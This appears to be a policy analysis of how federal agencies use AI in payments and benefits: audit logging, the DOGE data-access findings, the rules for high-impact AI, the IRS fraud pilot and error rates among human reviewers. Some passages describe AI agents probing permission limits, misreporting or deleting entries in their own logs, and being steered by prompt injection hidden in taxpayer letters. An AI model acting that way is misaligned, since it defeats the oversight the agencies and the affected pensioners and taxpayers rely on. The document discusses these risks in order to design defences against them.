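A wrongly stopped payment can do more harm than a wrongly made one of the same size. The government can absorb a mistaken $2,000 payment and try to recover it, but a pensioner who lives on that $2,000 may have no other money. As many as 12,000 people a year lose their Social Security and Medicare benefits because the government mistakenly records them as dead, according to Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social Security Thinks You're Dead?*. The Treasury returned a similar number of payments in fiscal 2026, although that figure counts payments rather than people.

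Some of these errors start when a letter goes unanswered. The Social Security Administration's *Identifying and Resolving Death Alerts* (2026) tells staff how to handle an unconfirmed report of a death. They try to contact the person or someone who can confirm the death, and if that fails, they send a letter. If 45 days pass without a reply or other proof, they are to consider the person dead and enter the reported date. Someone who is in hospital or has moved could miss the letter. An AI agent that later found the date in the database could not tell it from one taken from a death certificate unless the record also showed the source.

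The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) announced that the agency had added 17 million dates of death to records that lacked them since the start of the Trump administration. Most are probably correct, and missing dates also cause improper payments. But if one in a thousand were wrong, 17,000 living people would have a date of death on file.

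Social Security staff may need up to an hour to find out why someone was wrongly recorded as dead and restore their record, KTVZ reported. The bank may also have marked the account, so the Social Security Administration (2024) tells staff to ask the bank to remove its death marker. Otherwise, the bank will return later payments too. Staff must also stop any attempt to recover money the government has already paid.

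An agency that uses AI to flag payments should track how many people it wrongly left without money, and for how long, as carefully as it tracks the dollars it saved. It could also vary how long it holds flagged payments. A $2 million payment to a new vendor can usually wait a few days for a phone call. For a monthly pension that has gone to the same account for ten years, it may be better to send the money and check the flag before the next payment.

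### AI at four points in a payment

Flagging suspicious payments is the safest first use of AI in payment systems, and the Treasury already uses it for this. It credits machine learning and related techniques with helping to prevent and recover over $1.9 billion in check fraud in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined. The ordinary checks still apply to any bad payment the AI tool misses, and the agency can review a good payment flagged by mistake before anyone loses money. That second safeguard disappears if the agency lets flags stop payments automatically and has too few staff to review them. People who receive federal benefits generally also have the legal right to verification and notice described earlier, but a small company waiting for a contract payment does not.

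An AI agent that prepares payments can cause more direct harm, for example by entering $40,000 as $400,000. Validation would probably pass the larger amount if the account held enough money. Do Not Pay would not catch the error either, because the payee is genuine. The main safeguard left is the certifying officer, who may see the payment only as one line in a schedule of thousands. Software that checks every amount against the contract and the invoice would help, as long as it gets the contract and invoice figures from the original records and not from the agent.

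The law still requires a person to certify payments. An AI tool can help the certifying officer by sorting payments and flagging those that differ from earlier bills. But if the officer signs whatever it recommends, the government loses its only routine check on whether it owes the money. The Treasury's later checks can find a dead payee or a debt, but they can't establish whether a contractor delivered the ceiling lifts. The agency would probably discover a mistaken payment in an audit or when someone complained.

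Errors are hardest to correct when the payment is released. The Treasury can lawfully pay only what an officer has certified, so an AI agent at this stage should not be able to alter a payee or an amount. Software can enforce this by comparing the outgoing file with the certified schedule and blocking the file if they differ. The comparison has to use the right fields, because some differences are harmless. The inspector general found that the type of payment differed between the two main systems in 8 of 77 sampled cases. Officials said most of these differences were harmless and arose because the systems use different lists of categories. A program that blocked every payment with such a difference would have held up about a tenth of the sample.

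An AI agent that can release payments could also withhold them. In its audit, the inspector general checked whether the paying agency had requested each removal of a payment schedule and whether a Fiscal Service official had approved it. The same request and approval should be required when an AI agent proposes to cancel a payment. Otherwise, a single mistaken instruction could stop thousands of people's benefits without anyone deciding they were ineligible.

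## Audit logs and the detection of leaks

A pensions office can use an audit log to find out that an AI agent opened the wrong file, but usually only afterwards. How soon anyone finds out depends on who reads the log. In early 2025 the Fiscal Service kept logs and reviewed them regularly, but it did not learn that a payment file had leaked until officials examined a former employee's laptop.

### What makes a log usable

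A log entry should contain enough detail for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct the event months later. It has to include the account, the exact record, the action, the time, whether the system allowed the action, and the destination of any data that left the system. An entry showing only that an account opened the pension database is nearly useless, because the database may cover millions of people. System clocks also have to agree. If two differ by ten minutes, a file can appear to have left the network before anyone opened it.

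An agency has to collect audit logs, have a person or program review them, and then act on the findings, for instance by closing an account or warning the people affected. Officials sometimes cite the existence of logs as reassurance, but it shows only that the first step has been taken. In its Treasury audit, GAO found that the Fiscal Service fully met the controls on collecting and reviewing logs, but only partly met the one on identifying unauthorised use.

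A log is only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can change it. An administrator who can delete entries can hide their own mistakes, so a careful agency immediately sends a copy of each entry to a separate system that the administrator can't alter. The agency can also store in each entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and changing one character produces a different code. If someone edits an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the agency should keep recent hashes somewhere else.

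### The federal rules now in force

OMB's memorandum *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (22 May 2026) sets the current logging requirements. It replaced 2021 rules that, according to OMB, had made agencies keep vast quantities of logs without clear use. The new rules cover an agency's own systems and those that contractors run for it, but not national security systems or certain defence and intelligence systems.

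Logs must let an agency determine which identity performed an operation, which items it accessed, changed or destroyed, and whether anyone's privileges changed. After an incident, they must also show how much data it affected and what kind. Agencies have to move up a scale from Level 0 to Level 4, and a system's overall level is its lowest score on any element. Edwards (2026) reported CISA's release of a technical guide, the Logging Reference Architecture. The deadlines below run from its release date, 20 August.

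| Level | Equipment with usable logs | How long the agency keeps logs | How it protects them | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Retrievable for 6 months | Stores them | 18 December 2026 |
| 2 | 80% | Retrievable for 12 months | Encrypts them in storage | 16 February 2027 |
| 3 | 90% | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Also encrypts them in transit and hashes them regularly | 6 July 2027 |
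| 4 | 95% | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | Also grants access only when needed and requires two approvals to retire logs | None |

Staff can use searchable logs immediately but may have to restore retrievable ones from an archive first. The memorandum seems inconsistent about whether logs must be searchable. Its minimum requirements include keeping logs searchable for six months, but only Level 4 of the scale requires this, and OMB set no initial deadline for Level 4. An agency could apparently meet every initial deadline without meeting this minimum requirement.

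The scale's requirements are also weaker for reviewing logs than for collecting them. At Level 1, automatic alerts may cover less than half of the required events, and staff may consult those alerts case by case. CISA's guide should help, because its self-assessment covers whether a logging plan works in practice. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* gives some of the questions, such as whether the logs are usable and the data timely.

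OMB mentions AI as a tool for attackers and as a way to analyse logs, but sets no separate requirements for AI agents. Its general requirements still apply, since an agent's query is an operation like any other. Agencies must give logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a suspected compromise. Auditors have had more trouble getting records. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reported that GAO could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access at six agencies.

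### Watching someone else's screen

None of these requirements would have captured what the DOGE team member whom GAO calls employee A saw "over the shoulder" of Treasury bureau staff. Any log entries from the lookups would have been attributed to the staff who ran them, and would have looked to a reviewer like ordinary work.

GAO had no log to consult, so it tried to contact employee A, but it had received no response by the time it published its report.

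A simple office rule might have solved this by requiring staff to record the viewer's name, the system and the reason before showing anyone restricted data. Better software probably would not have. The rule has a real weakness, since it depends on a junior employee being willing to make a senior visitor wait.

AI tools can produce the same gap. If an employee opens a tax record and lets an AI tool read the screen, the tax system logs only the employee's access. The employee might have read one line while the tool copied the whole page. An agency can close this gap by blocking screen-reading tools on computers that open sensitive systems, or by giving the tool its own account.

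### The file on more than 350 people

At employee A's request, a bureau employee supplied a spreadsheet of payments that the United States Agency for International Development had made between 22 and 24 January 2025. It named more than 350 people, some of them agency employees and some private individuals, and gave the amount each had received. Employee A emailed it to employee B, who forwarded it to two DOGE staff at the General Services Administration on 30 January. Bureau officials said that employee B did not have approval to share it.

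The bureau had data loss prevention software, but officials had set it mainly to catch personal information going to recipients outside the federal government. They said staff send so much payment information to other agencies each day that checking it all would be impractical. The bureau also reviewed a daily report of outgoing emails with personal information, but that report left out mail to federal agencies too, so it could not catch leaks to those agencies that the software missed.

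Officials found the email while examining employee B's laptop after the resignation on 6 February, at least a week after it was sent. The Treasury disclosed it in court declarations in March. The bureau rated the disclosure "low risk" because the file had no Social Security numbers, addresses or dates of birth. That seems reasonable for most people on the list. However, GAO could not confirm that the privacy officer had agreed, because the discussion took place by phone and the official had since retired, so agencies need to record their decisions about a leak in writing, as well as the leak itself.

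GAO recommended that the bureau either block unencrypted payment information from leaving the bureau or include email to other agencies in its reviews. The bureau agreed and promised more controls on email. Blocking may be difficult, because software that checks only whether an attachment is password-protected would not have stopped this spreadsheet. The file had a password, but Employee B had typed it in the same email, so GAO treated the file as effectively unencrypted.

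Another control on the same laptop worked immediately, blocking a USB storage device that employee B tried to connect. GAO could not determine what employee B wanted the device for, and connecting one did not in itself break the bureau's rules. The bureau had decided in advance to block all such devices, so the control did not depend on anyone noticing an alert.

An agency can make a similar decision about an AI agent's email. Software that looks for nine-digit numbers may miss a paragraph in which the agent describes "the retired teacher on Elm Street" and her pension, though the paragraph reveals as much as a spreadsheet row. Restricting where the agent can send anything is safer. The bureau's staff may need to write to thousands of people at other agencies, but an agent that prepares one monthly report may need only one recipient.

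### The National Labor Relations Board

The National Labor Relations Board handles disputes between employers, workers and unions. On 14 April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked in its IT department, told Congress that DOGE staff had arrived in March, unlawfully accessed the board's case systems and allowed possible foreign actors to steal data. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he saw around 10 gigabytes leave the network, much of it from a system that holds witness testimony, companies' confidential information and union members' personal details. He also alleged that DOGE staff had concealed their activity, but said he could not attest to what they wanted with the data or did with it.

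A spokesman for the National Labor Relations Board denied that DOGE had requested or received access and said an internal investigation had found no breach, according to MPR News' *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025).

The finding in the title of GAO's April 2026 report, that DOGE staff "Did Not Access IT Systems", applies only to 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two DOGE staff were formally assigned to the Board. GAO left out the earlier period to avoid overlapping with the Board's inspector general, so it did not test the allegations about March. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Labor watchdog opens investigation into DOGE whistleblower claims after NPR reporting* (2025) covered the start of the inspector general's investigation in May 2025. That investigation was still open in July 2026.

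GAO's conclusion looks solid for the months it covered. The two staff asked for access to seven human resources systems, and the Board approved access to two of them. The staff had to sign in to a main network account before they could reach either system. GAO checked the logs for those accounts and found no sign-ins. Board officials said the two staff never collected their laptops.

GAO could not check what the accounts would have allowed because the Board deleted the accounts for the individual systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to observe them. According to the Board's paperwork, one of the two could have created user accounts, deleted documents from personnel files, and both submitted and approved changes to pay. For three other systems, the requests were oral and nobody had written down the level of access.

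A WIRED article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), described the deletion as the loss of the records showing what DOGE had accessed and when. That goes further than GAO did, since the main sign-in logs survived. The deletion was still poor practice, particularly because GAO had begun its audit in April 2025. The Board had already disabled the accounts, which was enough to keep people out, and it could have saved a copy of each account's permissions before deleting anything. The same applies to a retired AI agent, since an investigator may first want to see what permissions it had.

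### What to log when the user is an AI agent

An ordinary database log shows that an agent's account opened Ruth Keller's pension record. It doesn't show whether the agent was handling her change of address or had opened the record for no good reason. To find out, the pensions office needs to record six kinds of event or detail:

1. Instructions. The office keeps the exact task and the version of the standing rules the agent received.

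2. Data retrieved. The log identifies each record and the fields returned, including letters and web pages, since any of them might contain a prompt injection.

3. Tool calls. Each entry gives the tool, the details the agent filled in and the result.

4. Permission checks. Refusals matter as much as approvals. Forty refusals in a minute may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way around a limit.

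5. Delegation. If the agent passes work to another agent, the log shows what it sent, what came back and what authority went with it.

6. The responsible person. This is the employee who set the task or, for a scheduled job, its named owner.

A shared case number should connect all of these records. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged its tool calls, but internal auditors found that nobody could trace them to the decisions they had influenced. The auditors also found that the agents had been applying an outdated policy and asking customers for checks that were no longer needed. Security testing had caught neither problem. This is the developers' account of one deployment, but a benefits agency could easily make both mistakes.

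Guda and colleagues concluded that messages between agents were better evidence than individual model calls. If one agent finds documents, a second interprets them and a third makes a decision, a log of each model's inputs may not show which document led to the decision.

An entry for one lookup in Keller's case could look like this (all details are invented):

```
Time:              2026-12-03 14:22:07 UTC
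Case:              ADDR-48213
Responsible:       M. Ortiz, caseworker
Agent:             address-agent, version 3.2
Instructions:      address-change rules, version 12
Delegated by:      none
Tool:              find_pensioner
Record:            0093317, revision 8
Fields returned:   name, postal address, date of birth
Permission check:  allowed (case open, assigned to agent)
Previous entry:    hash 9f3c71...
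```

An investigator can see from the log entry who was responsible, why the system allowed the lookup and what the agent received. The entry doesn't repeat Keller's address or date of birth, but the revision number lets the investigator find the version of her record that the agent saw, even if someone has changed the record since.

### Shared accounts and self-written logs

The responsible person's identity is the easiest part of the log to lose. Suppose twenty caseworkers use the agent through one service account, a login that belongs to a program. Every lookup appears under the same name. If one of them looks up a former spouse, the log shows that the lookup came from the office but not which caseworker made it. OMB's rule would not necessarily prevent this, because it requires the identity "used for performing operations", which could be the shared account.

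Sharing an account also hides unusual behaviour. If 20 caseworkers share an account and each normally looks up 50 people a day, the log shows 1,000 lookups. When one of them looks up 30 extra people, the total rises by only 3 percent, too little to stand out. If the log recorded each caseworker separately, that person's count would rise by 60 percent.

Guda and colleagues found that agents' service accounts also tend to have too much access. The company's procedures treated every user as an employee with a job description, so its agents received accounts with far more permissions than any one task required.

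The gateway between the agent and the pension system should log each call as it passes through. The agent must not write the log, because a language model that misunderstood what it did will describe it wrongly, and one misled by a hostile letter may leave out the important step. The gateway should send each entry to storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. If the agent can edit files on the machine where the log sits, it could delete entries while tidying up, without intending to hide them. The agent's own explanation is worth keeping as a separate document that investigators can compare with the log.

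*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, by Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), supports this design by comparing an agent's model to the user of a computer. An operating system doesn't rely on users to enforce their own limits, so a protected part of the system checks what they do. The researchers examined four popular agent programs and found that all four controlled file access with the same privileges they used to process incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text processing may therefore also reach the access controls. The programs were general-purpose assistants that people install themselves. An agency's system might be better separated, but the agency should test whether it is before relying on its logs.

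### When the log becomes a sensitive record

A complete log of an agent's work can reveal more than any database it searched. Pirch and colleagues note that an agent's intermediate messages may contain sensitive data that its user never sees. If the pensions office saved every message in full, the log would gradually become a second copy of its files, with letters, medical notes and bank details in one place. If staff regularly searched that log by pensioners' names, it might be a system of records under the Privacy Act and need its own public notice.

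Recording references instead of contents, as in the sample entry, avoids most of this. It fails when the original is no longer available, for example if the agent read a web page that has since changed. The office could keep full copies of that material in a separate store with a short expiry date that investigators can open only with a second person's approval. This slows investigations, but a thief who steals the everyday log gets much less.

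### When AI material is a federal record

Deleting a log may also be illegal if the log is a federal record, because agencies can destroy federal records only under an approved schedule. In August 2026 the National Archives explained how this applies to prompts, answers and logs, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

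Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system for official work. The ChatGPT answers that DOGE used to select humanities grants for cancellation seem to qualify, while an employee's abandoned research questions probably don't.

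The rules for keeping logs are less satisfactory. An audit trail of everything an agency's employees do with AI doesn't become a federal record just because the agency keeps it. It becomes one if, for example, the security department captures part of it for an investigation. But nobody knows in advance which entries an investigation will need, and until someone asks for them, the main protection for many entries may be OMB's retention period of up to a year. GAO was able to publish its Treasury findings fifteen months after the events partly because the logs still existed when it looked.

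The guidance also describes AI as something employees consult. The five common uses it lists are research, summaries, first drafts, meeting notes and revision, and none involves an agent changing data in another system. Its general test probably covers an agent that decides a benefit claim, since agencies must document their decisions and essential transactions. An agency would be wise to settle the question in writing before it turns on the agent. It should also make sure it receives the logs, because the National Archives says material on an outside company's platform has not necessarily been "received" by the agency.

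### Estonia's data tracker

Estonia lets residents help review access to their records. A data tracker on the national online portal shows them which public bodies have looked up their data in participating databases, and when. A resident who finds a strange entry can ask the agency to explain it or complain to the data protection authority. The tracker does not cover every database, and some lookups, such as those in criminal investigations, can stay hidden.

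Estonians can often see whether an agency's own staff have accessed their records. Americans have no comparable right, because the Privacy Act's accounting of disclosures leaves out access by those staff.

Evidence that the tracker reduces snooping is thin. Estonian authorities have punished officials for looking people up without a good reason, so lookups do leave usable evidence, but these cases don't establish that improper lookups have become rarer or that the tracker, rather than internal checks, was responsible. A better test would compare improper lookups in a database before and after it joined the tracker. Residents can spot some false justifications more easily than auditors can, since a pensioner knows at once that she never applied for the benefit someone was supposedly checking.

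AI agents could make such a page hard to use. An agent that checks every pensioner against the death records each night would add 365 entries a year to each pensioner's list, and a single lookup by a nosy neighbour would be easy to miss. The portal would have to group routine matches and show them separately from the times when a person or an agent opened an individual file.

### How soon someone has to look

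A log can prevent a leak by deterring an employee who knows that someone will check it, or by triggering software that blocks the next action. Deterrence doesn't work reliably on an AI agent, which has no job to lose. Telling the agent that its work is monitored may change what it does, but an agency shouldn't count on that.

Blocking therefore matters more, and it has to be quick. The number of records exposed is roughly the rate of access multiplied by the time until a person or program stops it. By the time a supervisor reads a daily report, a clerk who improperly opens 50 files a day has seen 50, while an AI agent that opens one a second has seen 86,400. With a weekly review, the agent would have seen more than 600,000, but an automatic alert that cut off its account within a minute would limit the loss to 60. A cap of 200 files a day would limit the agent to 1,400 in a week, even if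 nobody read the log.

Later review is still useful if someone can reverse the damage. If an agent has entered a wrong address for 300 pensioners, a good log lists all 300 and points to the earlier version of each record, so the office can restore them in an afternoon. A log can't undo the disclosure when an email has reached a stranger, but it can at least show whose data the email contained. The Social Security Administration could not identify whose data was in the records its DOGE team shared through Cloudflare.

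## Human review and the rules for high-impact AI

An audit log helps an agency repair an AI agent's mistake after it has happened. Agencies usually also promise that a person will check the AI's work before it affects anyone. The main federal policy on this is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memorandum usually called M-25-21. It set minimum practices for high-impact AI and required agencies to stop using any such AI that did not comply. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) still treated the memorandum as the controlling policy.

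### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include privacy and civil rights, health and safety, and access to jobs, credit, housing and critical government services. Vought presumed that some uses are high-impact, including deciding who may keep a benefit and detecting fraud against government services. An agency official can rebut the presumption in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the official.

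A tool that denies claims by itself is clearly a principal basis for the denials, but one that summarises claims for a caseworker is harder to classify. Vought wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but added in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision.

Agencies had placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not" by April 2026, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be clearer, though it might also cover a search tool that only finds the right file. Under the current wording, agencies have removed only some uses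 from the rules. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across two years of inventories and found that 85 percent of those flagged as risky in 2024 were still flagged in 2025. Agencies had downgraded 32, justifying more than half of those changes by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

The most detailed reading of "principal basis" comes from OPM and concerns hiring. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advised that an AI summary is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. The agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials in practice "ratify AI outputs" without such a review, or if an official's written reasons for rejecting someone merely restate the AI's. OPM consulted OMB, but the advice is not an official OMB determination.

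FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports an objection from Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that a tool's summaries and recommendations could weigh heavily on a hiring decision and still escape the minimum practices. Kupor's conditions partly answer this objection, because an official who actually works from the record depends less on the summary. Kupor also advised that an agency cannot merely assert human review but must document facts showing that the official's own judgment justified the decision. But an agency that documents this is exempt from the minimum practices for that tool, including testing before deployment, so it may never measure how often its reviewers miss the tool's errors. Kupor does ask agencies to sample the output for accuracy when AI screens applicants' documents, though each agency decides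 how much sampling is enough.

### The minimum practices

For high-impact AI, Vought requires seven practices:

1. Testing before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use. An agency that can't inspect a company's model must test it from outside, for example by sending it questions and checking the answers.

2. An impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk.

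3. Monitoring after deployment, including periodic human review, to catch harm and changes in the tool or its data.

4. Training and assessment of the employees who act on the output.

5. Human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.

6. A timely human review and a chance to appeal for people whom the decision harms, "when appropriate".

7. A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate.

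In the fifth practice, Vought did not specify whether a person must approve every decision, how long the person should spend on each one, or how many errors the agency may miss. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a veteran could not sue merely because the VA had skipped a test. The veteran would have to rely on other law, such as the Privacy Act's rules on notice.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable, and people affected should be able to opt out when possible. Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular tool, after finding in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew each waiver every year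 and report it to OMB within 30 days.

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses and a summary of each waiver and each decision to rebut the presumption, with reasons. They don't have to publish the impact assessments or test results.

### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring each high-impact AI tool into compliance or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and several did not reply. The VA had filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

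Other agencies reclassified AI uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. The Department of Energy did this for two deployed uses, including Microsoft's Copilot. Reclassification can be correct, since a general office assistant may not be used to make decisions about people. Waivers were rare. The one FedScoop described was also at Energy, for a document search tool, even though the department did not classify the tool as high-impact.

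The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. The agency also disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews, which the earlier inventory had listed as not yet deployed, had been running since June 2025.

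These records show how many forms agencies completed, but they contain much less information about how well anyone checks the AI's work. For example, an agency can list "human oversight" in its inventory for a tool whose reviewers approve everything.

### What vendors may do with the data

A reviewer inside the agency can't see what a company does with the records its model receives, so the contract has to control that. OMB's companion memorandum on contracts, M-25-22, requires agencies to stop vendors from using non-public agency data to train public or commercial AI without explicit consent, according to PilieroMazza's *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies*. Contracts must also state who owns the data and the intellectual property.

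A ban on training does not require a company to delete its transcripts, so an agency should also set a deletion date. OMB's memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) likely exempts an ordinary word processor in which AI only suggests text or corrects spelling, even though an employee could open a benefits letter in it.

### Three points at which a person can review

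"Human in the loop" can describe three different arrangements. In the strictest, an employee approves each action before it happens, so an AI agent can't suspend a pension until the employee approves it. The employee has a chance to prevent every error, but the process is slow, and someone who approves hundreds of routine actions may stop checking them.

In the second, the agent handles ordinary cases and sends unusual ones to a person, so the employee spends time where it seems most useful. But the software determines which cases are unusual, and an agent that misreads a letter with high confidence won't send that case to anyone. The agency needs to send reviewers a random sample of ordinary cases too, or they will never see that kind of mistake.

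The third is review after the action. It suits actions that the agency can easily reverse, such as sorting mail, but it works badly for suspending a pension, because the pensioner may miss a rent payment before anyone reviews the decision. M-25-21 does not prescribe any of the three, so an agency could describe any of them as human oversight.

### The IRS fraud pilot

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is trying a version of the first arrangement. Its existing machine-learning models flag anomalies in tax returns, and the IRS compares the flagged returns with other data to find likely identity theft or fraud. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) reported on 13 November that the agency is piloting an AI agent to help with the next steps. Jim Clifford, the IRS's director of return integrity and compliance services, said the agent would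 read the taxpayer's response, summarise it, build a case and pass it to an employee to decide. He called the agent's tasks "clerical, rote work" and said people would always make the judgments. He gave no date for deployment.

Organising correspondence is a sensible job for an AI agent, and doing it faster helps taxpayers who are waiting for refunds. Summarising takes more judgment, because whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters.

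Suppose the IRS questions Daniel Reyes's tax return because he reported higher wages than his employer did. He replies with a six-page letter. Page five is a corrected wage statement from his employer, which settles the matter in his favour. An AI agent summarises the letter, writing that Reyes disputes the discrepancy, blames his employer and reported $9,000 more than the employer's original figure. All of this is true, so an IRS employee who checks each line of the summary against the letter will find no mistake. The employee may still rule against Reyes because the summary omits the corrected wage statement.

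Wording can have a similar effect. "Claims that his employer made an error" raises more doubt than "provides a corrected statement". The agent also influences when the employee decides. If it presents the case as ready, the employee may not think to ask Reyes for a missing document. A suspected fraudster may have written the letter, so it could contain hidden instructions meant to produce a favourable summary.

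The IRS could reduce these risks by having ordinary software list every page the taxpayer sent and by making the agent link each statement to its source. The employee should read the full response before deciding against a taxpayer. This would take some of the time the agent saves, but the employee would still get an organised file and a draft reply. During the pilot, the IRS could also give some employees the file without the summary and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who had both. If the two groups decided similar cases differently, the summary would be influencing decisions, and checking the files again could show whether it made them better or worse.

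Outsiders may find the pilot hard to track. GAO reported in March 2026 that 65 of the agency's 126 active AI uses were exempt from public reporting because they were sensitive or used for research. The agency's internal inventory also left out several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases.

### Review after staff cuts

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department security lead, called a human in the loop "untenable", citing staff cuts. Will reports that Rojas also wanted national rules on AI and "kind of" disagreed with what he described as the administration's view that AI companies should have free rein.

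His conditions for letting agents work alone, mainly minimal privileges and well-monitored networks, limit an agent that strays outside its task, but they don't help a person whose claim an agent wrongly denies while doing the job it was given. His approach therefore makes more sense for routine IT work than for benefits decisions.

Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favours human review, saying that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers how they may and may not use AI. Choosing models carefully and training staff may reduce the errors a reviewer has to catch, but these measures don't provide someone to do the review.

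The IRS has lost many of the people who would understand its AI tools. It shed about 40 percent of its IT staff and 80 percent of its executives in 2025, according to GovExec's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). GAO found that one research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full- or part-time, and that the IRS had no plan to fill the gaps, though it agreed to write one.

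An agency with staff shortages could also seek a waiver by arguing that human oversight has become an unacceptable impediment to its operations. The Chief AI Officer would still need a written risk assessment for that particular tool. Granting a waiver for this reason would be strange, because it would let the agencies with the fewest people to notice errors stop looking for them.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

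Neither M-25-21 nor the OPM memorandum states how often reviewers catch AI errors, and Clifford gave no figure for the IRS pilot. The nearest federal evidence is that the Fiscal Service accepted incomplete appointment forms, and a missing signature is much easier to spot than a fact missing from a fluent summary.

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent prepares 100,000 cases a year and makes an error in 2 percent of them, or 2,000. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, 800 remain. If a heavier workload lowers the share they catch to 30 percent, 1,400 remain. The table adds two other ways to reach the same totals.

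| Hypothetical arrangement | Errors by the agent | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check every case and catch 60% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Heavier workload, reviewers catch 30% | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Better agent, but reviewers relax and catch 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Reviewers see only exceptions, which contain half the errors, and catch 60% of those | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |

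In the third row, the agency halves the agent's error rate but gains nothing because its reviewers come to trust the agent too much. In the fourth row, the reviewers are as careful as in the first but never see half of the errors.

Reviewers also introduce errors. If they overturned 1 percent of the 98,000 correct cases, they would add 980 errors, more than the 800 they missed in the first row. An agency that counts only how often its employees overrule the AI can't tell these errors from real corrections.

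### When review is a real constraint

Reviewers need enough time. Twenty people each working 2,080 hours a year could spend about 25 minutes on each of the 100,000 cases. If the agency cut the team to ten, they would have about 12 and a half minutes per case, which may be enough to read a summary but not six pages of correspondence and the tax return behind them. False flags in payment screening take up reviewers' time in the same way.

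Reviewers also need the source record in a form they can use. Permission to open the original letter is of little use if finding it in another system takes ten minutes. A certifying officer who signs for a payment needs the record too, and also risks having to repay the money.

The reviewer must be able to reject the AI's recommendation. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities caught errors in DOGE's reasons for cancelling grants, but catching them made almost no difference because he could not stop the cancellations. A reviewer's authority can also be weakened less obviously, for example if an employee has to write a page of explanation to disagree with the AI but only press one button to agree.

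Finally, the agency has to measure how many errors its reviewers miss. It can add invented cases with known errors to the queue, as long as it removes those cases before anyone acts on them. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, they probably catch between 53 and 67 percent of errors of that kind overall. The planted errors must include omissions like the missing page five, since those are the hardest to see.

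The agency also needs to check finished cases at random, because planted errors don't measure how often the agent makes mistakes. But small samples are weak evidence. In the hypothetical agency, rechecking 1,000 finished cases would find about 8 errors if reviewers were catching 60 percent and about 14 if they were catching 30 percent, a difference that chance could hide. With both kinds of measurement, the agency could limit how many cases the agent passes to each reviewer, and lower the limit when reviewers begin to catch a smaller share of errors.

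## Outside auditors, inspectors general and Congress

An agency that uses an AI agent writes the agent's instructions, keeps its logs and measures how many errors the agency's reviewers miss. Outsiders can check this only if they get the records. GAO, inspectors general and congressional committees all have some legal power to demand records, and federal employees can report problems on their own initiative. For more than a year in 2025 and 2026, several agencies ignored or refused GAO's demands.

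### GAO's route to a record

The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires every agency to give GAO the information it needs about the agency's duties, activities and finances. If an agency holds a record back, the Comptroller General can escalate in three steps:

1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, citing the legal authority and the reason for the request. The agency head has 20 days to respond and must describe what the agency is withholding and why.

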